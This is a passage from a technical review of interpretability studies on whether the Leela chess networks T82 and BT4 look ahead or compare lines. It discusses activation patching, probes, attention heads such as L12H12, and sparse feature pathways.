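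The knight puzzle only illustrates the procedure, which the team ran on puzzles with solutions longer than three moves. The log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, and so did blocking a random square.

This intervention had the most widespread effect, but it was also much larger than zeroing a single weight. Blocking h4 in 29 rook heads would remove about 1,800 weights. The two controls show that removing a similar number of weights is not harmful in general. They are weaker evidence of what the heads were doing, because a random square is usually irrelevant to the tactic, while the 3rd move's target is central to it whether the network is searching or recalling a pattern. A fairer control would block another square that matters to the combination but where no piece will land. Jenner and colleagues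 note that the piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler functions. A stored pattern that depends on which squares a rook controls would also need these heads.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The team first thought of looking for representations of future positions, but Jenner found this harder than expected. A simple probe can find a future position only if the researcher describes it in roughly the way the network represents it, and it was unclear whether the network would represent the most likely future position, several possible ones, or positions that depend on a particular move. The published probe looks for a future move instead.

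Its design copies the way L12H12 computes its weights. The probe receives the 1st move's target square, $t_1$, and gives every square $y$ on the board a probability of being the 3rd move's target:

$$\Pr(y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1}) + c\big).$$

Here $h_y$ is T82's list of 768 numbers for square $y$ after a given layer, and $h_{t_1}$ is the list for the first move's target square. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each list to 32 numbers, $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe starts from g6 and should pick out h4. A second probe of the same form then starts from h4 and should pick out d4, the square the rook comes from.

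Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy for the 3rd move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of T82 with random weights reached 15 ± 2%. Guessing among 64 squares would give under 2%, so the probe can predict some target squares from the input information that survives in a random network, but far too few to explain 92%.

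The filtering makes such a high figure possible. Every puzzle has one clear line, T82 would play that line, and even a weak network predicts the opponent's reply. Ordinary positions often have no single 3rd move to predict. The random network is also a limited control, because a trained network represents many things that a random one doesn't, such as attacked squares and undefended pieces, and a probe could combine these to make a good guess about where the 3rd move will land.

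Jenner told Filan that the probing result would be hard to interpret without the interventions. The team had subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, which often damaged T82's play, but so did random changes of similar size. They had no way to write a different future move into the activations and make T82 choose a move that prepared for it. Success would have been much stronger evidence that T82 uses the future move it represents to choose its current one, because an intervention can damage play for many reasons but is unlikely to produce preparation for a particular new move by accident.

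### The value output

The first version of the study, which Jenner and colleagues released in June 2024, examined only the policy output. For the conference version, they repeated the interventions to measure their effect on the value output, using the log-odds of a win instead of the log-odds of the correct move. The results were similar throughout. Disabling L12H12 lowered the log-odds of a win by 0.49 on average, about as much as it lowered those of the correct move. One other head, L14H3 in the last layer, had a large effect on the value output but not on the policy output.

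If T82 picks the knight sacrifice because it has computed the line to mate, then removing the information on h4 should also lower its estimated win probability. The estimate does fall, as the search reading predicts, but this is a weak test. As Jenner and colleagues point out, the move and win-probability outputs share almost all of their computation, so damage to the shared part should affect both, regardless of what information it contains. The experiment also measures only the drop in win probability, not its starting value, so it doesn't show whether T82 rates a position as clearly won whenever it finds the winning move.

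### Mostly sacrifices

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. Usually the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent takes it, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. Jenner and colleagues suggest that weak networks are especially bad at sacrifices, so removing the puzzles Little Demon 2 can solve leaves mostly sacrifices.

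Most of the experiments show the same pattern in both groups, but the effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the remaining 17%, or about 3,800, where the reply lands on a different square. The exception is head L12H12. In the smaller group, zeroing the link between the two target squares has less effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights, the reverse of the result for the whole dataset. Jenner and colleagues think the head may do something different in these positions, where patching it also has much less effect. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* also found the head most important in puzzles where the opponent recaptures, especially those where the line ends in mate.

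The headline averages therefore come mostly from puzzles in which the opponent accepts a sacrifice. They would presumably be smaller on the original mix of puzzles, and smaller still in ordinary play. Jenner observed informally that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions, and noted that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in quiet positions that add up over a game. He told Filan he guessed that some look-ahead always happens, but that heuristics often determine the move without it. The experiments cannot distinguish this from the mechanism being absent outside sharp positions.

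### The opponent's missing reply

If T82 works through the line move by move, it should represent the opponent's reply as well as its own next move, because the rook can mate on h4 only if the pawn has left h7 to capture the knight. However, the reply had little measurable effect.

The knight puzzle cannot show whether the network uses the opponent's reply, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and patching that square affects both moves. Jenner and colleagues therefore used the puzzles in which the reply lands elsewhere, and found that patching the reply's target square had no unusual effect. They also cut the link in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd move's, which had even less effect than cutting the link to the 1st move's. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* likewise reports that in longer lines, patching the squares of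 the opponent's moves has no significant direct effect, although probes can read those moves from the activations to some extent.

Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing effect. The first is that T82 may hardly need to represent the opponent's reply, because they selected puzzles in which it is nearly always obvious. The second is that patching may be the wrong way to test for this. If patching removed T82's information about the opponent's best reply, T82 would rate the sacrifice no lower and perhaps higher, so the log-odds of the correct move would not fall. The second explanation seems sufficient by itself. Jenner also mentions a head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, which the team never investigated.

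The absence of an effect fits a stored pattern slightly better than a line worked out move by move. A pattern for this sacrifice can include the rook's arrival on h4 without representing the pawn's capture, whereas a procedure that builds each position from the last has to represent the capture somewhere. But this is weak evidence, because the test could easily have missed a representation of the capture.

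### What a stored pattern would also have to mark

Jenner and colleagues state on their conference poster that transformers can learn to implement look-ahead in a single forward pass. They called the findings an "existence proof" in the June 2024 version of the paper and "clear evidence" in the conference version. In both versions, they claim only that some form of look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions, and they do not describe the algorithm. They acknowledge that every puzzle has one clearly best line, so the experiments could not test whether T82 compares several. They also warn that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. In a single case study of the larger BT4 network, Lin and colleagues report recovering the same phenomenon with a different method.

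p.b.'s objection was that a stored multi-move pattern would need the same information about h4. That covers the patching result, and the argument extends to the other experiments. T82 scores the knight move from f4 and g6, so what the pattern records about h4 has to travel to one of them, and cutting the link from h4 to g6 would spoil the choice. The pattern must also check what a rook on h4 would attack, which could be the work of the rook heads. And a network that marks h4 as part of a pattern gives a probe something to read. For p.b., the question is how the information got to h4, and none of these experiments addresses it.

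p.b. also drew on experience as a player. In a fast game, p.b. would play this very sacrifice instantly, after checking that the conditions of the pattern hold, and would not call that looking ahead. Calculating feels different, because it takes effort and goes through the position one move at a time. How a decision feels to a human is not much of a guide to what a transformer does, but the example does show that a strong player can take the rook's future square into account without working out the line.

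The uniformity of the results is harder to explain by recalled patterns. The 22,500 puzzles involve different pieces, squares and combinations, yet the important information tends to be on the 3rd move's target square. A single probe with about 49,000 parameters finds that square in 92% of them. If T82 had a separate detector for each combination, there would be no obvious reason for all the detectors to record their results in the same way.

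T82's policy output already requires every pattern that favours a move to leave its result on that move's source and target squares. Thousands of patterns could also mark future moves in a common format, and a head such as L12H12 could read those marks regardless of which pattern made them. A shared format is therefore weaker evidence of a general procedure than a shared way of computing the marks would be. L12H12 is a mixed case because it is used in many kinds of sacrifices but seems to do something else when the opponent's reply lands on another square.

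## Testing whether one mechanism serves all motifs and depths

Jenner and colleagues averaged over thousands of different tactics and concentrated on the 3rd move, so their results can't show whether T82 uses the same components for every kind of tactic, or whether it handles the 5th and 7th moves as it does the 3rd. Both should be true if T82 works lines out, whereas if it recalls patterns, its components should specialise by tactic or depth. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Diogo Cruz, 2025) tests both points on the same copy of T82, also using patching, ablation and probing.

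### Sorting lines by their target squares

Cruz labels each line by the squares on which its moves land. The first move is always 1. Each later move gets a new digit if it lands on a new square, or the earlier move's digit if it lands on the same square. In the knight sacrifice, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so the label is 112.

| Label | Example line |
|---|---|
| 112 | A knight sacrifices itself on g6, a pawn takes it there, and a rook mates on h4. |
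| 123 | A knight lands on c7, attacking the king and a rook. The king steps to d7, and the knight takes the rook on a8. |
| 122 | A rook gives check from e8, a bishop drops back to f8 to block, and the rook takes the bishop on f8. |
| 111 | A knight takes a pawn on e5, a bishop takes the knight, and a rook takes the bishop. |

The labels don't record which pieces move or where they start, but they do show when a piece is captured right after it moves, since that is the only way two consecutive moves can land on the same square. In set 112 the opponent captures the piece the player just moved, and in set 122 the player captures the piece the opponent just moved. The prefix M marks lines that end in mate and N marks the rest, so the knight sacrifice belongs to M112.

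Longer lines work the same way. In 11223, the player gives up or exchanges two pieces in a row on different squares, and the 5th move lands on a third square. Cruz ignored source squares after finding that splitting set 112 by them made no real difference to the patching results. The study covers only sets with at least about 50 puzzles. Because it compares 360 heads, a few of the differences between small sets could be due to chance.

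### Different heads for different lines

L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues singled out, mattered much more in set 112 than in the other sets. Patching it there lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 33%. This was the largest effect of any head in the three-move sets. In set 111, two heads in the layer before, L11H10 and L11H13, had larger effects than L12H12, but they had little effect in other three-move lines. In sets 122 and 123, no single head stood out. Patching the 3rd move's square still had a moderate effect in set 123, so T82 uses information about that square there too, presumably through many heads at once.

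Mate also makes a difference. Cutting L12H12's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's did more damage in M112 than in N112. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, links the same two squares. It hardly matters in three-move lines, and in five-move lines, unlike L12H12, it matters more when there is no mate. According to Cruz, it is most active when the opponent captures on the 1st move's square and the 4th and 5th moves land on different squares, especially if the 5th move returns to the 1st move's square. In lines with that return, L12H17 matters more in T82 than L12H12 does.

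This description of L12H17 is only approximate, because it doesn't fit 11222 and 12223, which Cruz also lists among the sets that respond strongly to L12H17 and hardly at all to L12H12. In 11222 the 4th and 5th moves share a square, and in 12223 the opponent's first reply lands away from the player's piece. The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are even less clear. Patching them affects some longer lines, such as 11111 and 11112, but cutting their links between the squares of the moves has little effect.

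These results favour recalled patterns less than they first seem to. A general procedure for working out lines would not seem to need one head for mates and another for everything else, but conventional chess programs search, and many of them also treat captures and checks differently from quiet moves. Cruz's sets are also much broader than motifs. Set 112 includes sacrifices of different pieces, on different squares and for different reasons, so a head that serves all of them is far more general than a stored version of the knight sacrifice on g6.

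Sorting puzzles by tactic tests specialisation by motif more directly. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) does this with Maia-3, a Chessformer-type network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a rating as part of its input, so the same network can play like a weak or a strong player without changing its weights. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much the score of a particular move changed, and averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by its effect.

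As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper into the eight-layer network for every kind of move. The shift was 0.88 of a layer for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and 0.52 to 0.55 for the same fork by other pieces. Litman then compared the solutions of Lichess puzzles with the best other move in each position. The extra shift was 0.30 of a layer for smothered mates, in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces, but only 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 for mates in one, two and three. It was also 0.10 for long lines without mate, so the type of tactic predicted the shift but the length of the line did not.

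Litman also found both shared and specialised heads. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, whichever piece made the fork. Two heads in later layers contributed more as rating rose, reaching 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500, and one of them follows the way a knight moves. This combination of a common base and more specialised later parts is roughly what p.b. expects of a pattern store. But a knight fork needs little look-ahead and Maia-3 predicts human moves, so the result is only indirect evidence about how Leela handles long lines.

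BT4 shows a hint of the same specialisation. When Lin and colleagues traced the knight sacrifice through that network, they found a feature in the last layer that brings information about the rook's mate back to g6. In another position, where a knight has to guard h7 against a threatened mate, a different feature in the same layer brings information from h7 back to the square where the knight lands. Both features do what L12H12 does in T82. With only one position for each, we can't tell how many other tactics either feature serves.

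### The same pattern two moves later

The evidence for reuse comes from comparing moves at different distances. Cruz labels any three successive moves, by the player, the opponent and the player again, according to their squares. The label is AAC if the opponent captures on the player's square and the player then moves elsewhere, ABC if all three squares differ, and ACC if the player captures the piece the opponent just moved. For the 3rd move, these are the sets 112, 123 and 122.

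Patching the 3rd move's square had the largest effect in 112, a smaller one in 123 and the smallest in 122. If T82 processes the 5th move as it does the 3rd, the same order should appear two moves later. Patching the 5th move's square did have a strong effect in 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and a barely visible one in 11233. The order was also the same among lines beginning 111 and among lines beginning 123.

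Three sets can be ordered in six ways, so there is a 1 in $6^3 = 216$ chance that three groups would all match the order for the 3rd move by chance alone. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Cruz described the rule after seeing the results, but the pattern is probably real. It was weaker for the 7th move, where AAC and ABC had about the same effect, both larger than ACC. There, the rule held only among lines whose first four moves had the same labels.

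The small effect in ACC lines may partly come from the method. In these lines the opponent's reply and the player's next move share a square, so patching that square removes information about both. Losing information about a good reply could make the player's plan look better, while losing information about the next move should make it look worse, so the two effects would partly cancel out.

Cruz found a similar regularity in L12H12. The head carries information to the 1st move's square from the squares of the 3rd, 5th and occasionally 7th moves, depending on where in the line the AAC or ABC pattern occurs. If the pattern occurs more than once, the head usually favours the later move.

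| Set | Pattern of moves 3 to 5 | Effect of patching the 5th move's square | What L12H12 mainly carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | AAC | Strong | 5th to 1st, and 5th to 3rd |
| 11234 | ABC | Moderate | 5th to 1st, more weakly |
| 11233 | ACC | Very weak | 3rd to 1st |
| 12334 | AAC | Largest of three sets beginning 123 | 3rd to 1st |
| 12344 | ACC | Smallest of the same three sets | No clear link between the moves |

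The last two rows contain the exceptions Cruz acknowledges. Set 12334 ends in AAC, so L12H12 should carry information from the 5th move, but it mainly carries information from the 3rd. Set 12344 begins with ABC, so there should be some transfer from the 3rd move to the 1st, but the head seems to do something else entirely. Seven-move lines beginning 123 don't show this transfer either.

In 12334, patching the 5th move's square still had the effect that the rule predicts, even though L12H12 doesn't carry the information. Some other part of T82 presumably does, so the regularity is more a property of the whole network than of this one head. A single head reused at every depth cannot explain all of it.

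### A reusable step or a broad pattern

A search procedure repeats one operation on each new position, so we should expect to find the same operation at the 3rd and 5th moves. A pattern learned for one exact combination would not transfer so easily. But the network could have learned a more general pattern, something like "the opponent captures on this square, and the decisive move lands on that one", which would apply wherever earlier layers had marked two such squares, however many moves separate them. This would also explain why L12H12 favours the later of two moves and responds most strongly to mates, since the decisive move usually comes at the end of the line.

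Cruz's wording reflects this ambiguity. The introduction presents the specialised heads as a challenge to the view that transformers merely memorise patterns, but the results section attributes the reuse to general pattern-matching mechanisms, and the conclusion says that the study cannot distinguish between the two.

The timing of the transfers gives some further evidence. If T82 worked backward from the end of a line one step at a time, information would go from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's, and then from the 3rd's to the 1st's. L12H12 can't make both transfers in turn, because an attention head moves information between all the squares at once, so whatever it brings to the 3rd move's square arrives too late for the same head to pass on. In 11223 and 11234 it also carries information straight from the 5th move's square to the 1st's, skipping the 3rd. So L12H12 runs once, applying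 the same rule to whichever squares fit, and is not by itself a step that T82 repeats to get further along a line.

A chain could still run through several heads. In 11223, L12H12 links the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's square in layer 12. In lines of this shape, L13H3 links the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square in layer 13, though its effect is weaker. A backward chain would need these two links in this order. Cruz measured them separately and did not test whether the same information travels along both. To test this, one could replace only what L12H12 delivers to the 3rd move's square and see whether L13H3 then passes something different to the 1st move's square. If it did, and the choice of move changed as a result, this would be much better evidence of a repeated step than the same head responding at two depths.

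Both parts of such a mechanism have precedents. In small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs, Xu and colleagues saw attention follow the path back from the target in a clear order across the layers. In BT4, Lin and colleagues found features in layers 1, 7 and 8 that have nearly the same function, passing information about a bishop's control to the squares it attacks. The output directions of these features have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0.17 is the average for random features. Training can evidently build the same operation into several layers, which a fixed-depth network needs in order to repeat a step. But these features represent what a bishop controls in the current position rather than where a line of moves leads.

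Even if the chain were confirmed, we still wouldn't know how T82 marks the future moves on their squares. By layer 12, the 5th move's square already holds information that is useful to move to the 1st move's square. Earlier layers may have produced that information by working through the line move by move or by recognising a familiar pattern. Cruz's experiments deal mostly with how T82 moves this information between squares, and less with how it first computes it.

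### How far ahead the effects reach

Cruz reports that T82 processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting the current move as the first. The seventh move is therefore the player's fourth turn.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. In set 1123456, where only the first two moves share a square, the probes became less accurate with each later move by the player. For the 7th move's square, they were only slightly more accurate than with a random network. Patching that square had a small effect, which varied considerably in size between sets. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is probably near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

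The seven-move experiments used weaker data than the others. There were only about 2,200 puzzles, a tenth of the original number, even though Cruz loosened the filter. The weak network could give the correct 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer mattered whether it could predict the opponent's reply. More of these puzzles may therefore be solvable without look-ahead. The filter also checked only that T82 favoured the first three moves of the solution. If T82 preferred a different 5th or 7th move, a probe trained to find the official one would miss it. The small number of puzzles can't fully explain why later moves were harder to read, because nearer moves in the same puzzles were easier, but the weaker data makes the seven-move limit less certain.

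In the five-move results for set 12345, the probes identified the squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, but they were less accurate on the opponent's 4th move than on the player's 5th. This is difficult to explain if T82 works forward through the line, because it would have to get past the 4th move to reach the 5th. A stored pattern might include the 5th move without the reply before it. However, the same 5th move may work against several replies, in which case T82 could determine the 5th move without settling on a single 4th move.

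A network can also solve puzzles that are longer than its internal look-ahead. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on forced mates, and its accuracy was 99.6% for mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. Accuracy did not drop suddenly after mates in four, which are seven moves long counting both sides' moves. This does not show that BT4 looks nine moves ahead to solve mates in five, because it can choose a good first move for simpler reasons and then see more of the line after each reply.

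### Three explanations of the limit

T82 may have too few layers to follow a line any further, because each step along the line may need one or more layers. Cruz found heads that carry information back to the present move in layers 12 and 13, and the last layer is layer 14, which leaves little room for further steps. Sandmann and colleagues read out T82's preferred move after each layer and had the resulting players compete. The rating rose from 1356 after layer 12 to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Play is therefore still improving quickly at the last layer, but this is weak evidence that the network needs more layers, because training optimises only the final output, and a much deeper network might also improve most at the end.

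Other results suggest that the number of layers is not the main obstacle. Ma and Sojoudi proved that in graph search, the distance a transformer can cover may double with each layer. Their basic construction needs each token's list of numbers to grow with the size of the graph, so the obstacle could be the network's width instead of its depth. Xu and colleagues' small transformer still could not learn problems of more than three steps when they gave it more layers. In Maia-3, the heads behind longer mates did not shift any deeper than those behind shorter ones as the rating rose, although Litman measured the change with rating and not the number of layers that a line needs.

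Another explanation is that T82's training included too few long lines. In most positions, the best move probably doesn't depend on the player's fourth turn, so training would rarely reward representing it. Long, clear lines are also scarce in puzzle collections. Cruz found only 2,200 suitable ones among four million Lichess puzzles, and Lin and colleagues had only 5,000 mates in five, compared with 20,000 of each shorter length. Leela learned from its own games, so these numbers are only a rough guide to its training data. The graph experiments show that training examples can matter a lot, since small networks got much further when trained on a mixture of short and long problems.

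The third explanation is that T82 recalls patterns and the patterns are short. A three-move pattern can occur in many games, but each additional pair of moves makes an exact repetition less likely, so the longest patterns would be rare or incomplete. Some BT4 features do have a short range. One in layer 8 responds to squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way, and this description fits 98.3% of the cases in which the feature is active. A network could combine several such patterns into a longer line, but how far ahead it could look would then depend on how well they fit together.

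All three explanations predict that performance will decline with distance, so separating them requires changing one possible cause at a time, not measuring the decline more precisely.

| Experiment | If T82 has too few layers | If it saw too few long lines | If its patterns are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train networks with different numbers of layers on the same games | Reach grows with the number of layers, in common and rare tactics alike. | Reach changes little. | Reach changes little, unless the extra parameters store more patterns. |
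| Add more long lines to the training data, but only for some tactics | Reach changes little. | Reach grows for the other tactics too. | Reach grows mainly for the tactics that were added. |
| Test an existing network on familiar and unusual lines of the same length | Both fail at about the same distance. | Both fail at about the same distance. | The familiar lines reach further. |

Comparing networks with different numbers of layers is the most obvious experiment, but the existing networks aren't sufficient for it. T82 and BT4 both have 15 layers, and they differ in width and training. Cruz studied only T82, and Sandmann and colleagues also intervened on only one network. For a proper comparison, researchers would train networks of, say, 8, 15 and 30 layers on the same games and repeat the probing and patching on each. Adding layers also adds parameters, which can store more patterns. To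 keep the total number of parameters the same, the researchers would need some deeper networks with shorter lists for each square and some shallow networks with longer lists.

The test on familiar lines needs no new training. In a well-known smothered mate, a knight checks on f7, retreats to h6 with a double check, and returns to f7 for mate after a queen sacrifice on g8. The sequence takes seven moves, counting both sides, but many club players have memorized it. One could compare lines like this with unusual seven-move mates that have equally few reasonable alternatives at each turn. Cruz's patching method wouldn't suit this particular mate because the 1st and 7th moves land on the same square, so the comparison would have to use other standard mates or rely on accuracy alone. In Go, ladders provide long lines built from one short, familiar step.

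Of the three experiments, adding long lines for only some tactics would be the most useful for settling the dispute. Suppose the new training examples contained long sacrifices against the castled king but no long lines that trap a queen. If the network then also looked further ahead when trapping queens, it would have learned something about following lines in general. If it improved only at attacks on the king, it would probably have learned longer patterns.

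## Testing whether alternative lines are compared

The experiments described so far each followed one line, the puzzle's solution. They could reveal look-ahead, but not search in Jenner's sense, which also requires comparing lines. Cruz looked for signs of comparison in T82, and Lin and colleagues looked for them in the larger BT4.

### Puzzles with two candidate moves

*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* includes an experiment on positions where T82 hesitates between two moves. Line A starts with T82's first choice and line B with its second. To keep the lines apart, Cruz accepted only puzzles that met a long list of conditions, including these:

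- The solution is three moves long and does not end in mate.
- T82 gives at least 30% to each of two first moves, and one of them is the solution.
- After either first move, T82 gives at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single 3rd move.
- The player's four moves (the 1st and 3rd of each line) land on four different squares.
- Some small change to the board leaves both first moves legal but makes both much less attractive to T82.

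Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 passed, or about one in 6,700. Cruz sorted these by target squares and plotted results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The plots therefore cover fewer than half of the 609, and each average is based on a small sample.

Patching the square of line B's first move consistently raised the odds of line A's first move, and vice versa. This is expected, because T82 reads the score of B's first move partly from that square. More interestingly, patching the square where B's third move lands often raised the odds of A's first move, and the same held with the lines reversed. The effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments, but they seemed especially large in the groups where the attention head L12H12 matters most.

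T82 apparently uses information about the later moves of both lines, not just one promising line. However, the plots show averages, and both squares would still matter on average if T82 represented only line A in some puzzles and only line B in others. Comparing the two effects puzzle by puzzle would show whether it represents both lines in the same puzzle.

The selection also limits what the experiment can show about comparison. A Lichess puzzle has only one winning move, so one of the two candidates is a mistake, even though T82 rates it almost as highly. If T82 had compared the two lines successfully, it would have rated the winning move clearly higher, and the filter would have excluded the puzzle. The sample therefore contains only positions where T82 either did not compare the lines or compared them unsuccessfully.

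### Competition in the softmax

Cruz takes the effect of the 3rd moves as evidence that T82 considers the longer-term consequences of alternatives. But because the probabilities add up to one, A's odds can rise without anything in the network comparing A with B. If $s_m$ is T82's score for move $m$ before the softmax, the log-odds of A are

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = s_A - \ln\sum_{m\neq A} e^{s_m}.$$

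The first term is A's own score, and the second depends only on its rivals. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama 2, uses the same algebra to prove that raising one option's score by $c$ raises its log-odds by exactly $c$. Lowering a rival's score also raises A's log-odds, by an amount that depends on how much probability the rival held.

Suppose moves A and B each have a 45% probability and all other moves share 10%. If patching the third move in B's line lowers B's logit by 1 and changes no other logit, A's probability rises to 63%, and its log-odds rise by 0.73. With A at 80% and B at 5%, the same change raises A's log-odds by only 0.17. Cruz chose puzzles where two moves have similar probabilities, which makes this side effect large.

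Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an answer can become more probable because its own score rose or because other answers' scores fell, and that these may involve different mechanisms. They recommend checking the scores of individual answers. This would be a good test for T82, because A's score depends only on the squares A moves from and to. If patching B's 3rd move changes A's own score, information about line B must have reached those squares. A's score would have to be measured relative to moves outside both lines, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the moves' probabilities. Cruz reports only changes in log-odds, which combine a move's own score with the scores of the other moves.

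The evidence on L12H12 points only to competition between lines. In positions with two lines, the head carried information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square within each line, but very little between lines. Cruz describes the two lines as processed independently.

One possible exception comes from positions in which two different first moves each force mate in two. Cruz found none among the Lichess puzzles and built some by hand. In the simplest, T82 chose neither mate. After Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves T82 preferred, it favoured the mates, and the attention head L12H12 attended to their squares much more strongly. The head linked g8 to f7 and c8 to d7, as expected within each line, but it also linked the mating square of one line to the first square of the other.

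Cruz suggests that T82 may be evaluating several winning lines together. A simpler explanation is that L12H12 matches any mating square with any square where a sacrifice might take place, whichever line each belongs to. If the network were comparing lines, a mate at the end of one line should count *against* the first move of the other, and we can't determine whether it does from a link between the squares.

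### Splitting BT4 into features

Cruz disturbed one line and measured the effect on the other. Lin and colleagues traced everything that contributes to each move, to see how much computation two moves share. The individual numbers inside BT4 are hard to interpret because each contributes to many computations at once, so Lin and colleagues trained simpler substitutes, called sparse replacement layers, to imitate each layer of the network. A transcoder imitates the feed-forward network, and a module called Lorsa imitates the attention heads.

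Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which at most 30 can be active on any square. A transcoder feature detects something about a square and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the feature is active, to that square's list of numbers. A Lorsa feature acts as a tiny attention head that gathers a single number from other squares. Because so few features are active at once, a researcher can often work out what each one responds to. In every layer, the substitute captures more than 60% of the variation in the original output, so up to 40% could lie outside the features.

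To build the pathway for a move, Lin and colleagues subtract the contribution of each active feature from BT4's residual stream, one at a time, and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, 200 in their case study and 100 in their statistics. Then they remove each of these again and link it to any later feature that changes by more than 10%.

Researchers compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves by dividing the number of features in both pathways by the number in at least one. With 100 features in each pathway, an overlap of 7.05% means that the two pathways share about 13 features.

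| Positions | Overlap of the top two moves | Approximate number shared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident: first move at least 80 percentage points ahead | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused: first move at most 20 points ahead | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The pathways for rival moves also had little influence on each other. In confident positions, removing one feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the rival move's pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call these measures cohesion and coupling, respectively.

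Softmax competition also affects the overlap figures, because Lin and colleagues select features by their effect on a move's probability. If two moves hold nearly all the probability, any feature that raises one lowers the other. Ranking only the features that support each move would then give almost no overlap, whatever the network does internally, while ranking features by the size of their effect in either direction would give almost complete overlap. The low figures suggest that Lin and colleagues ranked only supporting features, in which case some of the separation comes from the method.

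The coupling figure has different weaknesses. It averages positive and negative changes, which can cancel out, and a comparison might need only a few strong links among thousands of pairs. In confident positions, the second move has at most 10% probability, so there may be little to compare.

### A mate in one at 28.8%

Lin and colleagues' main case study is the position mentioned earlier, in which BT4 ranks a pawn capture above mate in one. White's queen on h3, supported by a bishop on d3, can give mate by taking the pawn on h7. BT4's other two main candidates are taking a knight on g7 with a pawn and capturing on d7 with the queen.

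Parts of the pathway make sense in chess terms. The three bishop features described earlier link d3 to h7, and blocking that link in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook on f7 defends, and it is active on g7, where the knight blocks the rook's path to h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. BT4 therefore uses correct information about h7, but something else prevents it from choosing the mate.

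That something involves White's own pawn on g2, which doesn't affect whether the queen gives mate. Lin and colleagues removed the pawn, and in a separate test kept it but removed the feature that detects it. The table shows BT4's raw scores, with probabilities in brackets.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
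| Pawn takes g7, check | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.26%) | −0.79 (1.20%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.61%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

These scores separate the two terms that Cruz's results combine. Without the pawn, the log-odds of the mate rise by about 3.3, with 1.55 from a rise in the mate's own score and 1.76 from a fall in its rivals' scores. If the scores of the two rival captures had fallen and no others had changed, the mate's probability would have reached about 73%.

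The rise in the mating move's own score is the closest either study comes to evidence that the network compares lines. The move is mate with or without a pawn on g2, yet BT4 scores it higher when the alternatives look bad. But a simple rule of favouring checks when one's own king is exposed would produce the same rise without BT4 computing how the alternatives turn out.

Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3, and removing the pawn feature weakens a feature for queen exchanges by 37%. They infer that the queen now seems unprotected, which favours moving it. They also found that a feature for threatened checks disappears from g2 and appears on g7, which makes the pawn capture there look risky.

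Their own tests suggest that these effects are small and leave most of the pawn's influence unexplained. Directly reversing the queen-exchange feature raised the mate by 3.62 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn raised it by 63. Copying the threat to g7 lowered the pawn capture by 3.2 points, compared with a fall of more than 35. An unprotected queen also doesn't explain why the queen capture on d7 became so much less attractive.

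### Features with a short range

Lin and colleagues also list 21 features whose meaning they checked against explicit rules. They measured precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active.

| What the feature responds to | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
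| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A pawn whose capture gives check or attacks the queen | 13 | 74.0% | 7.7% |
| The target square of the move BT4 favours | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A position that BT4 rates as nearly won | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

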